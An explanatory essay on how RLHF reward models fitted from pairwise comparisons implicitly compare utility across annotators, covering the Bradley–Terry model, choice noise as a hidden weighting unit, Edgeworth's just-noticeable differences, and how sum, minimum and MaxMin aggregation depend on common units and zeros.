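# Interpersonal comparison of utility in reward models learned from comparisons

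## How reward models are learned from comparisons, and what the comparisons leave open

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people value the response. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human judgments, most often choices between two responses, and then train the language model to write responses that earn a high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say it was central to landmark models such as InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022.

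Annotators, the people who make the choices, do not all want the same things from a language model. Some like a blunt answer that others find careless. A choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. Yet a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices trades one annotator's preferences off against another's. Economists use the term interpersonal comparison of utility for a judgment about whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss, where utility is a number for how much a person values something. Since the nineteenth century, many economists have doubted that any evidence can support such a judgment.

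### Collecting the comparisons

Comparisons are most useful where there is no correct answer to check against. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is wrong in the way that an answer naming the wrong president is, but a reader can still say which they prefer. People are also much better at recognizing good behavior than at writing rules for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the shift from explicit specification to learned evaluation.

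In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator prefers the second answer. The dataset holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but nobody can tell from these alone whether the annotator minded the wrong name or liked the caveat, or how strong the preference was.

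To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so some 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or haste, and some presumably comes from people wanting different things, but the agreement rate does not separate the two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that pairwise comparisons are still common and warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

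### From choices to numbers

The reward model itself usually starts out as a pretrained language model. Engineers remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. To fit that number to people's choices they need a rule that connects rewards with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) and r(y) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Then

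P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Suppose x has a reward of 5 and y a reward of 3. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that annotators will choose x with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so at a difference of 2 the odds on x are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

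Fitting works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to rewards. For each choice, the training program computes the probability that the current rewards give to the option the annotator chose, and assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the rewards implied an 88% chance of choosing x, the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chose x and 2.13 if the annotator chose y. The program then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. If many annotators compared the same pair and 88% chose x, the total penalty for that pair would be lowest when the reward for x exceeded the reward for y by about 2. In that sense, a fitted reward difference is a choice frequency expressed on a different scale.

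Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, and one choice cannot show how often people would choose the same way again. A program also could not use such data to fit an independent reward to each response. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that the rewards of a fixed set of items have a unique best fit (up to a constant) only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If a response never lost a comparison, for example, fitting would push its reward up without limit.

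Generalization fills the gap. The reward model computes its number from features of the text, and thousands of different pairs share features. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. If annotators prefer the more accurate response in most pairs, accuracy gets a large coefficient. The pairs behind that coefficient come from many prompts and, usually, many annotators, so the size of a reward difference already combines different people's judgments.

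### Training the language model

Developers then have the language model write responses to many prompts, score each response with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would drift toward text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the version they started with. They usually measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

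Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution to this problem in closed form. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training favors higher rewards. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 2, the one with the higher reward becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 2. The finished language model therefore depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards, so it matters where those sizes come from.

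Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method still relies on an implicit reward difference and still lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

### What the fitted numbers leave open

Adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted probability the same, because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, and (r(x) + 100) − (r(y) + 100) = r(x) − r(y). No number of comparisons could therefore distinguish the old rewards from the new ones. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. So a reward of 5 for a recipe and 3 for a piece of legal advice is not evidence that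 anyone valued the recipe more.

This freedom is harmless in the standard procedure, because the extra factor e^(β·100) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues chose a constant by shifting the rewards so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

The scale of the fitted rewards depends on a convention about choice noise, the random part of people's choices. Modelers ordinarily fix the size of this noise in advance because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains, they cannot identify it from the choices without some outside calibration. If annotators chose without noise, always taking the response they value more, their choices would reveal only how they rank the responses.

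### Order, intensity and comparison between people

*Ordinal* information covers only order. Suppose an annotator, Ines, ranks a direct answer to a medical question above a hedged answer, and the hedged answer above a refusal. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 express that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. *Cardinal* information also covers the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, Ines's gap between the direct and hedged answers might be three times her gap between the hedged answer and the refusal. Multiplying all her utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change this ratio, just as the ratio of two temperature rises is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

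Ordinal comparisons can mislead a developer even when only one person's preferences matter, because they don't record how strong those preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two language models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100, while the other is better by 0.2 on each of the remaining two. Counting wins favors the second model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred of the available models. The preferences in the proof are the developer's alone, and Whitfill and Slocum explicitly state that they are not combining different people's preferences.

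Even if we knew how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another, that alone would not let us compare utilities between annotators. Suppose a second annotator, Tom, likes the refusal best and the direct answer least, and prefers the refusal to the hedged answer twice as strongly as he prefers the hedged answer to the direct one. Suppose also that we know all of this exactly for both annotators, and that the developer picks the response with the highest total utility, the kind of rule that John Harsanyi defended with a theorem in 1955.

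| Response | Ines | Tom | Total | Tom, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hedged answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Both versions of Tom's column describe him equally well, because his order and the proportions between his gaps are the same in each. Yet the direct answer wins with one version and the refusal with the other. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise this problem for rewards that a program infers from people's behavior. Doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, even though the same behavior remains optimal for that person. With one person, the doubling would matter little, since a developer could undo it by halving β. With two people, the result depends on the size of Tom's unit relative to Ines's, which no fact about either person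 alone can determine.

Economists saw the difficulty long before reward models existed. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody would ever discover the difference if it ran in the same ratio in all directions. *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983) reprints the passage. Lionel Robbins gave the doubt its best-known form in his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He argued that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income than B does, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and no test can decide between them. Robbins concluded that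 any such comparison contains "an element of conventional valuation" and has no place in pure science. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the problem as one of measurement, remarking that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure to find how their units relate. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) uses this remark as its epigraph.

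The obvious reply is that people make these comparisons all the time. The economist I. M. D. Little argued that calling one person happy and another miserable already compares their mental states, and that behavior is good evidence for such comparisons. Robbins had admitted that people make them but thought they rested on convention, since different societies assume different things about who is capable of how much satisfaction. Narens and Luce point out that two people can agree on every question of the form "does this matter more to me than that does to you?" while each has a distorted picture of the other's utilities, as long as one distortion is the mathematical inverse of the other. Couples and old friends may therefore agree about whose wish is stronger without having measured anything. This weakens the appeal to everyday agreement, but it hardly shows that the comparisons are meaningless.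 Caradonna and Raines recently worked out when a group's preferences allow a common unit at all. They don't claim that the unit tracks what anyone feels, and where several units are possible, choosing among them requires further economic or moral considerations.

Robbins could leave the matter there, because an economist is free to decline to compare. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his differences with a fellow economist, Roy Harrod, as "very slender". The developer of a language model has less freedom to decline, because one deployed model serves both Ines and Tom. Halpern and colleagues say that when annotators disagree, reward modeling combines preferences as well as doing statistical estimation, and it fixes the tradeoffs implicitly. Suppose one of Tom's units, in his original column, counts for k of Ines's. If their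 gains and losses are simply added, the direct answer wins when k is below 4/3 and the refusal wins when k is above it. So far as gains and losses decide the matter, a developer who releases a model that answers directly has acted as if k were below 4/3, even if no one at the company chose a value for k.

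## Choice noise as the hidden unit of reward

The convention of fixing the amount of choice noise in advance does little harm when a developer studies one person, but it determines how much each person counts when the developer adds up several people's rewards.

### What one person's choices can identify

Suppose annotator i values a response x at u_i(x), but at the moment of choosing a random error disturbs the value of each response. Perhaps i skims a paragraph or clicks too fast. Call the typical size of these errors s_i. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and

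P(i chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i(x) − u_i(y))/s_i))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the noise written out. Multiplying all of i's utilities and s_i by ten leaves the fraction in the exponent unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. An annotator with a utility gap of 2 and noise of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with a gap of 4 and noise of 2. If all of the second annotator's utilities are double the first's, the two have the same choice probabilities on every pair, so no set of comparisons can distinguish them, however large or well chosen. The choices therefore identify only u_i/s_i, a person's utility measured in units of that person's own noise.

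That is enough to compare the sizes of one person's utility gaps, as long as the person's noise is the same for each pair. Ines valued the direct answer at 4, the hedged answer at 1 and the refusal at 0. If her noise were 1, she would choose the direct answer over the hedged one 95% of the time and the hedged answer over the refusal 73% of the time. The log-odds are 3 and 1, so her first gap is three times her second. A different noise level would change both log-odds but not their ratio.

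The problem arises when the developer adds the rewards fitted separately for Ines and Tom. The sum is u_Ines/s_Ines + u_Tom/s_Tom, so each person's weight is one divided by their noise. Suppose their original utilities were on one scale. With noise of 1 for both, the direct answer beats the refusal by 4 to 3. If Tom's noise is only one half, his fitted rewards double and the refusal wins by 6 to 4. Tom wants the same things as before, but he reads more carefully, so he picks the refusal over the hedged answer 98% of the time instead of 88%. The refusal wins whenever his noise is below three quarters of hers.

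Anyone who reads the sum as total utility has therefore assumed that all annotators are equally noisy. The assumption is easy to miss because it usually enters as a convenience. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, let every annotator have different utilities, write the choice probability with a single noise level for all of them, and then set that level to 1 for simplicity. The step costs nothing while the utilities serve only to predict choices. It becomes a substantive claim when somebody takes u_i as a measure of how much annotator i cares. (A single model fitted to everyone's pooled choices treats decisive people differently.)

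### Annotators who never waver

As Tom's noise shrinks toward zero, his fitted rewards grow without limit, like the reward of a response that never loses a comparison. Suppose he compares the refusal with the direct answer ten times and picks the refusal every time. A reward gap of 5 leaves a total penalty of about 0.07, a gap of 10 leaves about 0.0005, and any larger gap lowers the penalty further. Likewise, if all of Tom's choices agree with one ranking of the responses, the program can always improve the fit by scaling up all his rewards.

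In practice, developers get a finite number by regularizing, which means adding a penalty for large rewards to the training loss, and this penalty sets Tom's scale. If the penalty is half the square of the reward gap, ten consistent choices yield a gap of about 1.6. With a penalty one tenth as strong, they yield 3.4. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses another common fix, adding half a win and half a loss to each pair's record. Under that rule, a perfect record gives a gap of 3.0 after ten comparisons and 5.3 after a hundred. Tom's influence would therefore depend on a setting the engineer chose and on how many pairs the company paid him to judge, and an annotator who understood this could gain influence just by being consistent.

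### The case for noise as the unit

One response is to accept the weights. On this view, a person's noise is a reasonable unit of utility, and dividing their utilities by it is the right way to put people on one scale.

The idea is older than the Bradley–Terry model. Nineteenth-century psychologists had measured how much heavier a weight must become before a person notices, and the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth wanted to measure pleasure in the same way. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he proposed as a first principle that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If one pleasure is n times as many just-perceivable steps above zero as another, then giving it to one person is worth as much as giving the other to n people. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he called the equality of the steps "a first principle incapable of proof"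 and likened it to the rule in probability that treats indistinguishable cases as equally likely.

The modern version comes from Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. They start from Luce's 1956 observation that nobody can taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, although everyone can taste a spoonful. So they assume that person i prefers x to y only if u_i(x) − u_i(y) exceeds a threshold δ_i, the just-noticeable difference. Psychologists usually define it as the smallest difference that a person detects 75% of the time. As with u_i and s_i, multiplying u_i and δ_i by the same number changes nothing, so an analyst can set every δ_i to 1.

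That makes a common unit available, but it does not yet oblige anyone to use it. The obligation comes from an axiom that Argenziano and Gilboa call Consistency. Suppose a change affects what one person receives and leaves everyone else's share exactly as it was. Then society should prefer the change if that person does, and should regard it as too small to matter if that person can't tell the difference. From this they prove that social utility must be

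u_0(x) = c + Σ (δ_0/δ_i) · u_i(x_i)

where x_i is what person i receives, c is a constant and δ_0 is the smallest difference that society takes notice of. The formula holds for any two allocations that differ by a whole number of just-noticeable steps for each person. The second half of the axiom produces the weights. A step that Ines can only just notice must also be one that society can only just notice, and the same goes for Tom, so both steps have the same social value. If society were allowed to notice more than the person concerned, many other sets of weights would satisfy the axiom.

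With logistic noise of scale s_i, a person chooses the option they value more 75% of the time when the utility gap is s_i times the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 s_i. Dividing by this just-noticeable difference is therefore the same as dividing by choice noise, up to a factor shared by everyone. A developer who fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each annotator and adds the results is in effect following Edgeworth's rule.

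The rule gives attractive answers in some cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred meters from the car to the door, while a healthy one may not, so the rule gives the close parking space to the disabled driver. A dollar makes a noticeable difference to a starving person but not to someone who spends $500 a day, so the rule supports progressive taxation. Argenziano and Gilboa stress that the rule needs no separate moral judgment about whose needs are greater. Once we accept "one person, one jnd", we only need to ask psychologists how just-noticeable differences behave.

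Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), reaches the same unit by another route, which he first published in 1975. He assumes that an option is better if at least half of the people noticeably prefer it and nobody in the other half noticeably objects. As a limiting case, welfare stays the same if half of the people gain one step, an amount just too small to notice, and the other half lose one step. Suppose this happens twice and the halves trade places the second time, except that one person gains both times and another loses both times. The first person is then two steps up, the other is two steps down, everyone else is back where they began, and welfare hasn't changed. One person's step must therefore be worth as much as another's. Argenziano and Gilboa object that, under Ng's assumption, it is better to take a cent from someone who won't notice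 and give it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Their own axiom never directly implies that such a transfer is better, because it applies only when a single person's share changes. That restriction makes the axiom awkward to apply to a shared language model, because hardly any change to the model affects just one user.

Edgeworth concluded that if some people get more pleasure from the same means, they should receive more, because this produces the greatest total pleasure. Few people would now accept that conclusion. He also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with what he called evolution. His mathematics gave unequal people equal shares only in a famine, and *Mathematical Psychics* accordingly denies that utilitarianism implies equality. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces this position to his earlier work of 1877 and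 describes the framework as built on a hierarchical view of evolution that made social inequality look natural. One can keep his unit without sharing his opinions about who is sensitive, but the unit still gives more to people who make finer distinctions. Among annotators, that ability often depends on eyesight, training or sleep.

### Visibility, expertise and fatigue

In one pair that Ines judges, the worse response misspells "receive". In another, it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. She will spot both errors almost every time. If she picks the better response 99% of the time in each pair, both fitted gaps are 4.6. If she picks it 99.9% of the time in the dose pair, that gap is 6.9, one and a half times as large. Telling 99% from 99.9% would take hundreds of repeated judgments, and preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair. Even with unlimited data, the gaps would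 not measure how much is at stake. For the dose to matter 500 times as much as the spelling, Ines would need log-odds of 2,300 in favor of the better response, and nobody is that reliable. If one click in a thousand is a slip of the finger, no fitted gap can exceed 6.9.

One could defend Edgeworth by saying he meant to count steps. In a series of responses that runs from a safe dose to a lethal one, each just noticeably worse than the last, the number of steps may be very large. This avoids the ceiling, but the count depends on how finely a person distinguishes doses. A pharmacist would count more steps than a patient would, even though the patient is the one taking the drug.

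Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case of this kind, in which an exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one go to two drinkers, only one of whom is a connoisseur. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the bottles and the other drinker perceives few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, and suggest that the reason is that the other drinker could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it. In a two-period model, the best plan may give that person some of the good wine early on, so that both people can enjoy it later.

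That answer works for acquired tastes, but in annotation the people who discriminate poorly may already have the most at stake. Suppose a copy editor and a reader who is still learning English compare two explanations. The editor prefers the more elegant one and picks it 98% of the time, out of professional habit. The learner needs the plainer one to understand the answer at all, but finds both hard to read and picks the plainer one only 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are about 4 and 1, so the elegant explanation comes out ahead. The parking example was persuasive because the driver who notices the distance is also the one who suffers from it. Here the learner's difficulty with English makes the choice more important and also makes it noisier.

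Fatigue has a similar effect within one person. Suppose Tom's noise doubles between morning and late afternoon. All his fitted gaps halve, and a response he chose 88% of the time he now chooses 73% of the time. If he is tired enough, his choices approach 50–50 and he looks indifferent. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can feel, but choice noise also includes misreading and boredom, and it is hard to see why a bored person's preferences should count for less.

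Xing reanalyzed a perception experiment that gives some evidence of how much people differ. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known and was the same for everyone. The slope relating this gap to a participant's log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If the bars had been responses and a developer had added up the separately fitted rewards, the participant with the steepest slope would have had six times the weight of the one with the shallowest. Nobody knows whether language model annotators, who judge prose rather than angles, differ as much, but a factor of six would be more than enough to reverse the result for Ines and Tom.

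### Rationality coefficients and known rewards

To separate utility from noise, a researcher needs further data or a further assumption beyond the choices themselves. In research on how robots learn from people, the inverse of the noise, b_i = 1/s_i, is called the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work mostly left the coefficient at 1 or set it to another convenient value, and they tried to measure it.

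They did so with a calibration task. The experimenter gives the person a scoring rule, such as points for each color of square a robot crosses on a grid, and asks for judgments according to that rule. Because the experimenter knows the scores, only b_i is unknown. If one path is worth 2 points more than another and the person picks it 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so b_i is one half. In simulations, a few answers on each of four known scoring rules were enough to learn rewards almost as well as with the true coefficient. In a study with seven people, calibration improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. For comparisons, which the participants found easy, calibration did no worse than setting b_i to the default of 1.

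Ghosal and colleagues also found that guessing the coefficient too low is safer than guessing it too high. If a program overestimates how carefully a person chooses, its estimates become too confident and fit the person's mistakes. This advice applies to learning one person's utilities and does not carry over to adding up several people's. Log-odds of 2 imply a utility gap of 2 if b_i is 1 and a gap of 4 if b_i is one half. A developer who halved Tom's coefficient to be safe, but not Ines's, would double Tom's weight in the total.

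Using calibration to compare Ines's preferences with Tom's requires two assumptions. The first is that people are as noisy when they follow their own preferences as when they apply somebody else's scoring rule. This may be false, since an annotator may apply a rule scrupulously but judge poems by feel. If it holds, calibration expresses each person's preferences in points. The developer must then also assume that a point is worth the same to Ines and Tom, and the calibration task provides no evidence for that. Calibration is also difficult outside the laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on being able to give a person a reward function to follow, and that how to obtain the coefficient in practice remains an open question.

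### Scale heterogeneity and a shared reward

Researchers who study consumer choice met the same problem when they compared groups of shoppers. A group with larger fitted coefficients might care more about price and quality, or might just choose less erratically. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere analyzed this in 1993, and in 2010 Denzil Fiebig and colleagues built the difference in noise into a general model of choice. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply such a scale heterogeneity model to reward learning. They write the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

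σ(annotator's profile) × (difference in reward)

where the reward is the same for everybody and the scale σ depends on the annotator's age, education, location and so on. If Ines picks a response 95% of the time and Tom picks it 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 3 and 1. Since the model allows them only one reward between them, Ines's scale must be three times Tom's. One freedom remains, because doubling every σ and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. They remove it by fixing one known term of the scale function in advance.

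They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs of responses from PRISM, whose 1,500 annotators come from 75 countries. The estimated scale was higher for annotators aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group (0.28), and higher for people somewhat familiar with language models (0.20). It was slightly lower for people unsure whether they had ever used one (−0.08). Fluency in English hardly mattered (0.01), although the confidence interval excluded zero. The researchers read a high scale as a sign of rationality or expertise. The data would look the same if older annotators cared more about the differences between responses but were just as error-prone as everyone else, because σ, like a single person's fitted reward, combines how much people care with how error-prone they are.

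The model can separate noise from utility because it assumes that all annotators share one reward. This is sensible when they are trying to judge the same thing, such as which answer names the right president. When they want different things, the model treats their disagreement as error, even though such conflicts are the reason noise has to be separated from utility. Between the direct answer and the refusal, Ines has log-odds of 4 in favor of the direct answer and Tom has log-odds of 3 against it. With one reward for both, the model can fit their choices only by giving one of them a negative scale, and Liu and colleagues interpret a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. If most annotators resembled Ines, the fitted model would imply that people with Tom's profile tend to choose the worse response.

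### When attention varies from pair to pair

So far, each person has had a single noise level. The spelling error and the editor's elegant prose suggest that this is too simple, since some differences are easier to see than others. Xing therefore lets the noise vary with the pair. The log-odds for a pair are a·Δ plus a default term, where Δ is the difference in reward the annotator would see after careful thought, a is the attention the pair receives, and the default captures habits such as favoring a familiar format. A comparison can then be hard because the responses are close in value or because the difference is hidden, as with a subtle error in a fluent answer. In both cases the choices come out near 50–50, and under the Bradley–Terry model, both imply a small difference in reward.

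Uneven attention can change the order of the learned rewards as well as blur their sizes. In one of Xing's examples, annotators who thought carefully would value responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and they have no default habits. The difference between B and C is obvious, while A's advantages over the other two are hard to notice. At one of the noise levels Xing considers, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

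The log-odds of the annotators' choices are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and only 0.4 for A over C. Rewards that matched the first two figures would put A ahead of C by 2.4, so no rewards can match all three. In the best fit, B's large margin over C raises B's reward above A's. More data would not help, because the example already uses the exact choice probabilities.

A more flexible reward model would not help either. Xing proves that without default habits, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can fit the choice probabilities exactly, given suitable levels of attention for each pair. If the defaults can also vary freely, any rewards can fit. Assuming that every pair receives the same attention and that there are no defaults would identify the rewards up to scale. Without that assumption, a researcher needs data other than the choices, and Xing suggests response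 times.

It is uncertain whether such reversals are common. Xing looked for signs of them in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds came from inconsistencies that no single set of scores can reproduce, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It could also come from mixing voters who want different things. So the votes are compatible with uneven attention but are not strong evidence for it.

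Uneven attention would also undermine the case for noise as a unit. Edgeworth's rule needs a single just-noticeable difference to divide by for each person. If Ines detects misspellings at a glance but dosage errors only with effort, she has one unit for spelling and a much coarser one for medicine. Her fitted rewards then can't be used to compare even her own two concerns, let alone to weigh them against Tom's.

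## Which ways of combining people need a common unit or a common zero

Adding people's rewards requires a common unit, and choice noise is a doubtful one. Three well-known alternatives to adding are to look only at the worst-off person, to multiply people's gains over some starting point, and to use only the order in which each person ranks the responses.

Suppose Ana values response A at 3 and response B at 5, while Ben values A at 4 and B at 1. The table shows which response wins under each rule for these numbers and after two changes to them. The winner's score is listed first.

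| Rule | Original numbers | Ana's numbers doubled | 10 added to Ben's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A (7 to 6) | B (11 to 10) | A (17 to 16) |
| Minimum | A (3 to 1) | A (4 to 1) | B (5 to 3) |
| Product | A (12 to 5) | A (24 to 10) | B (55 to 42) |
| Ranks | Tie | Tie | Tie |

No number of comparisons could tell us which column is right, because choices fix neither the scale nor the constant of anyone's utilities.

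### Units and levels

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting four conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another if everybody prefers it. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no single person may dictate the result. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended this framework by letting the rule use numerical utilities. He required the rule to produce the same ranking from any two sets of numbers that carry the same information, so that arbitrary features of the numbers would not affect the result.

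Whether two sets of utility numbers carry the same information depends on which comparisons between people we accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines seven possible assumptions. One treats utility as cardinal but allows no comparison between people, so we may replace each person's u_i with a_i·u_i + b_i, choosing a positive a_i and any b_i separately for each person. If *units* are comparable, a must be the same for everyone, but each b_i is still free. We can then say that Ben loses more than Ana gains in moving from A to B (3 against 2), but not that Ben is better off than Ana under A. If only *levels* are comparable, we may apply any increasing function to the numbers, as long as it is the same for everyone. We can then say that Ben is better off than Ana under A, but not that his loss is larger than her gain.

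Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility holds even with cardinal utilities if they can't be compared between people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that the cardinal information doesn't help because comparing two gaps in a person's utility takes at least three options, and under Arrow's third condition the ranking of A against B can't depend on a third option. If Ana's utilities are 3 for A and 5 for B, the ranking can use only the fact that she prefers B.

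When rewards are fitted separately to each person, their levels can't be compared across people, and their units can be compared only if the developer treats everyone's choices as equally noisy.

### The sum

For the sum, comparable units are enough. Adding 10 to Ben's numbers raises both options' totals by 10, so the winner stays the same. Adding is also almost the only method available when only units are comparable, provided that the ranking depends only on the numbers, treats Ana and Ben alike, and favors anything they both prefer. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove this in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, with an argument they credit to John Milnor.

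If we lower A by half a point for each person, the totals tie. The lowered A gives (2.5, 3.5) and B gives (5, 1). Since it doesn't matter who has which number, we can write each pair in increasing order, as (2.5, 3.5) and (1, 5). Each position's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract the smaller number in each position from both pairs, which leaves (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). In increasing order, these are the same pair, so the lowered A is exactly as good as B. Ana and Ben both prefer the real A to the lowered one, so the real A must be better than B. Similar steps work for any numbers and any group of people.

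Harsanyi derived the sum differently, from preferences over lotteries. Caradonna and Raines have added a version that does not simply assume comparable units. They prove that a planner who makes only the comparisons a shared unit justifies, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add people's utilities.

The common unit need not be exact. If we multiply Ana's numbers by k, the sum favors A whenever k is below 1.5. Someone confident that k is between 0.5 and 1.4 can choose A without measuring k more precisely. Sen called this partial comparability, and proposed ranking two options only when every admissible set of units produces the same ranking. Roberts recounts Sen's example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. Disputes between annotators are seldom so lopsided. If k might be anywhere from 1 to 2,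 this method leaves A and B unranked.

### The worst-off person

The minimum depends on levels but not on the sizes of the gaps between them, so in this respect it needs less information than the sum does. Suppose we square all four numbers, which keeps them in the same order. Ana now has 9 for A and 25 for B, and Ben has 16 for A and 1 for B. The minimum still favors A, by 9 to 1, but the sum switches to B, by 26 to 25.

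For rewards learned from comparisons, though, it needs more. The minimum is safe only if everyone has the same factor and the same constant, so it requires a common unit and a common zero, while the sum requires only the unit. (Doubling Ana's numbers happened to make no difference to the minimum in the table, but dividing them by ten would make B the winner, by 0.5 to 0.3.)

This affects a method that researchers have proposed for language models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from the observation that a single reward model fitted to several groups implicitly learns a weighted combination of their preferences. The method uses a separate reward model for each group. As *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) writes the objective, training then maximizes

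min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − penalty

where r_g(x, y) is group g's reward for response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and the language model's responses, and the penalty is the usual one for moving away from the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the method among those that make the rule for combining people more explicit, which is a real advantage over pooling everyone's choices.

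But suppose Ana and Ben each stand for a group, and we add 10 to every reward in the reward model for Ben's group. The reward model still fits the group's comparisons as well as before. Its expected reward rises by 10 whatever the language model does, so Ben's group may never have the lowest expected reward, and training would then serve only Ana's group. In practice, the constant added to a group's rewards depends on details such as the reward model's initial parameters, unless the developer sets it deliberately.

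Centering each group's rewards at zero means assuming that an average response is equally good for every group. If Ben's group finds most responses nearly useless and Ana's group is happy with most of them, centering erases the inequality that a rule that favors the worst-off group should correct.

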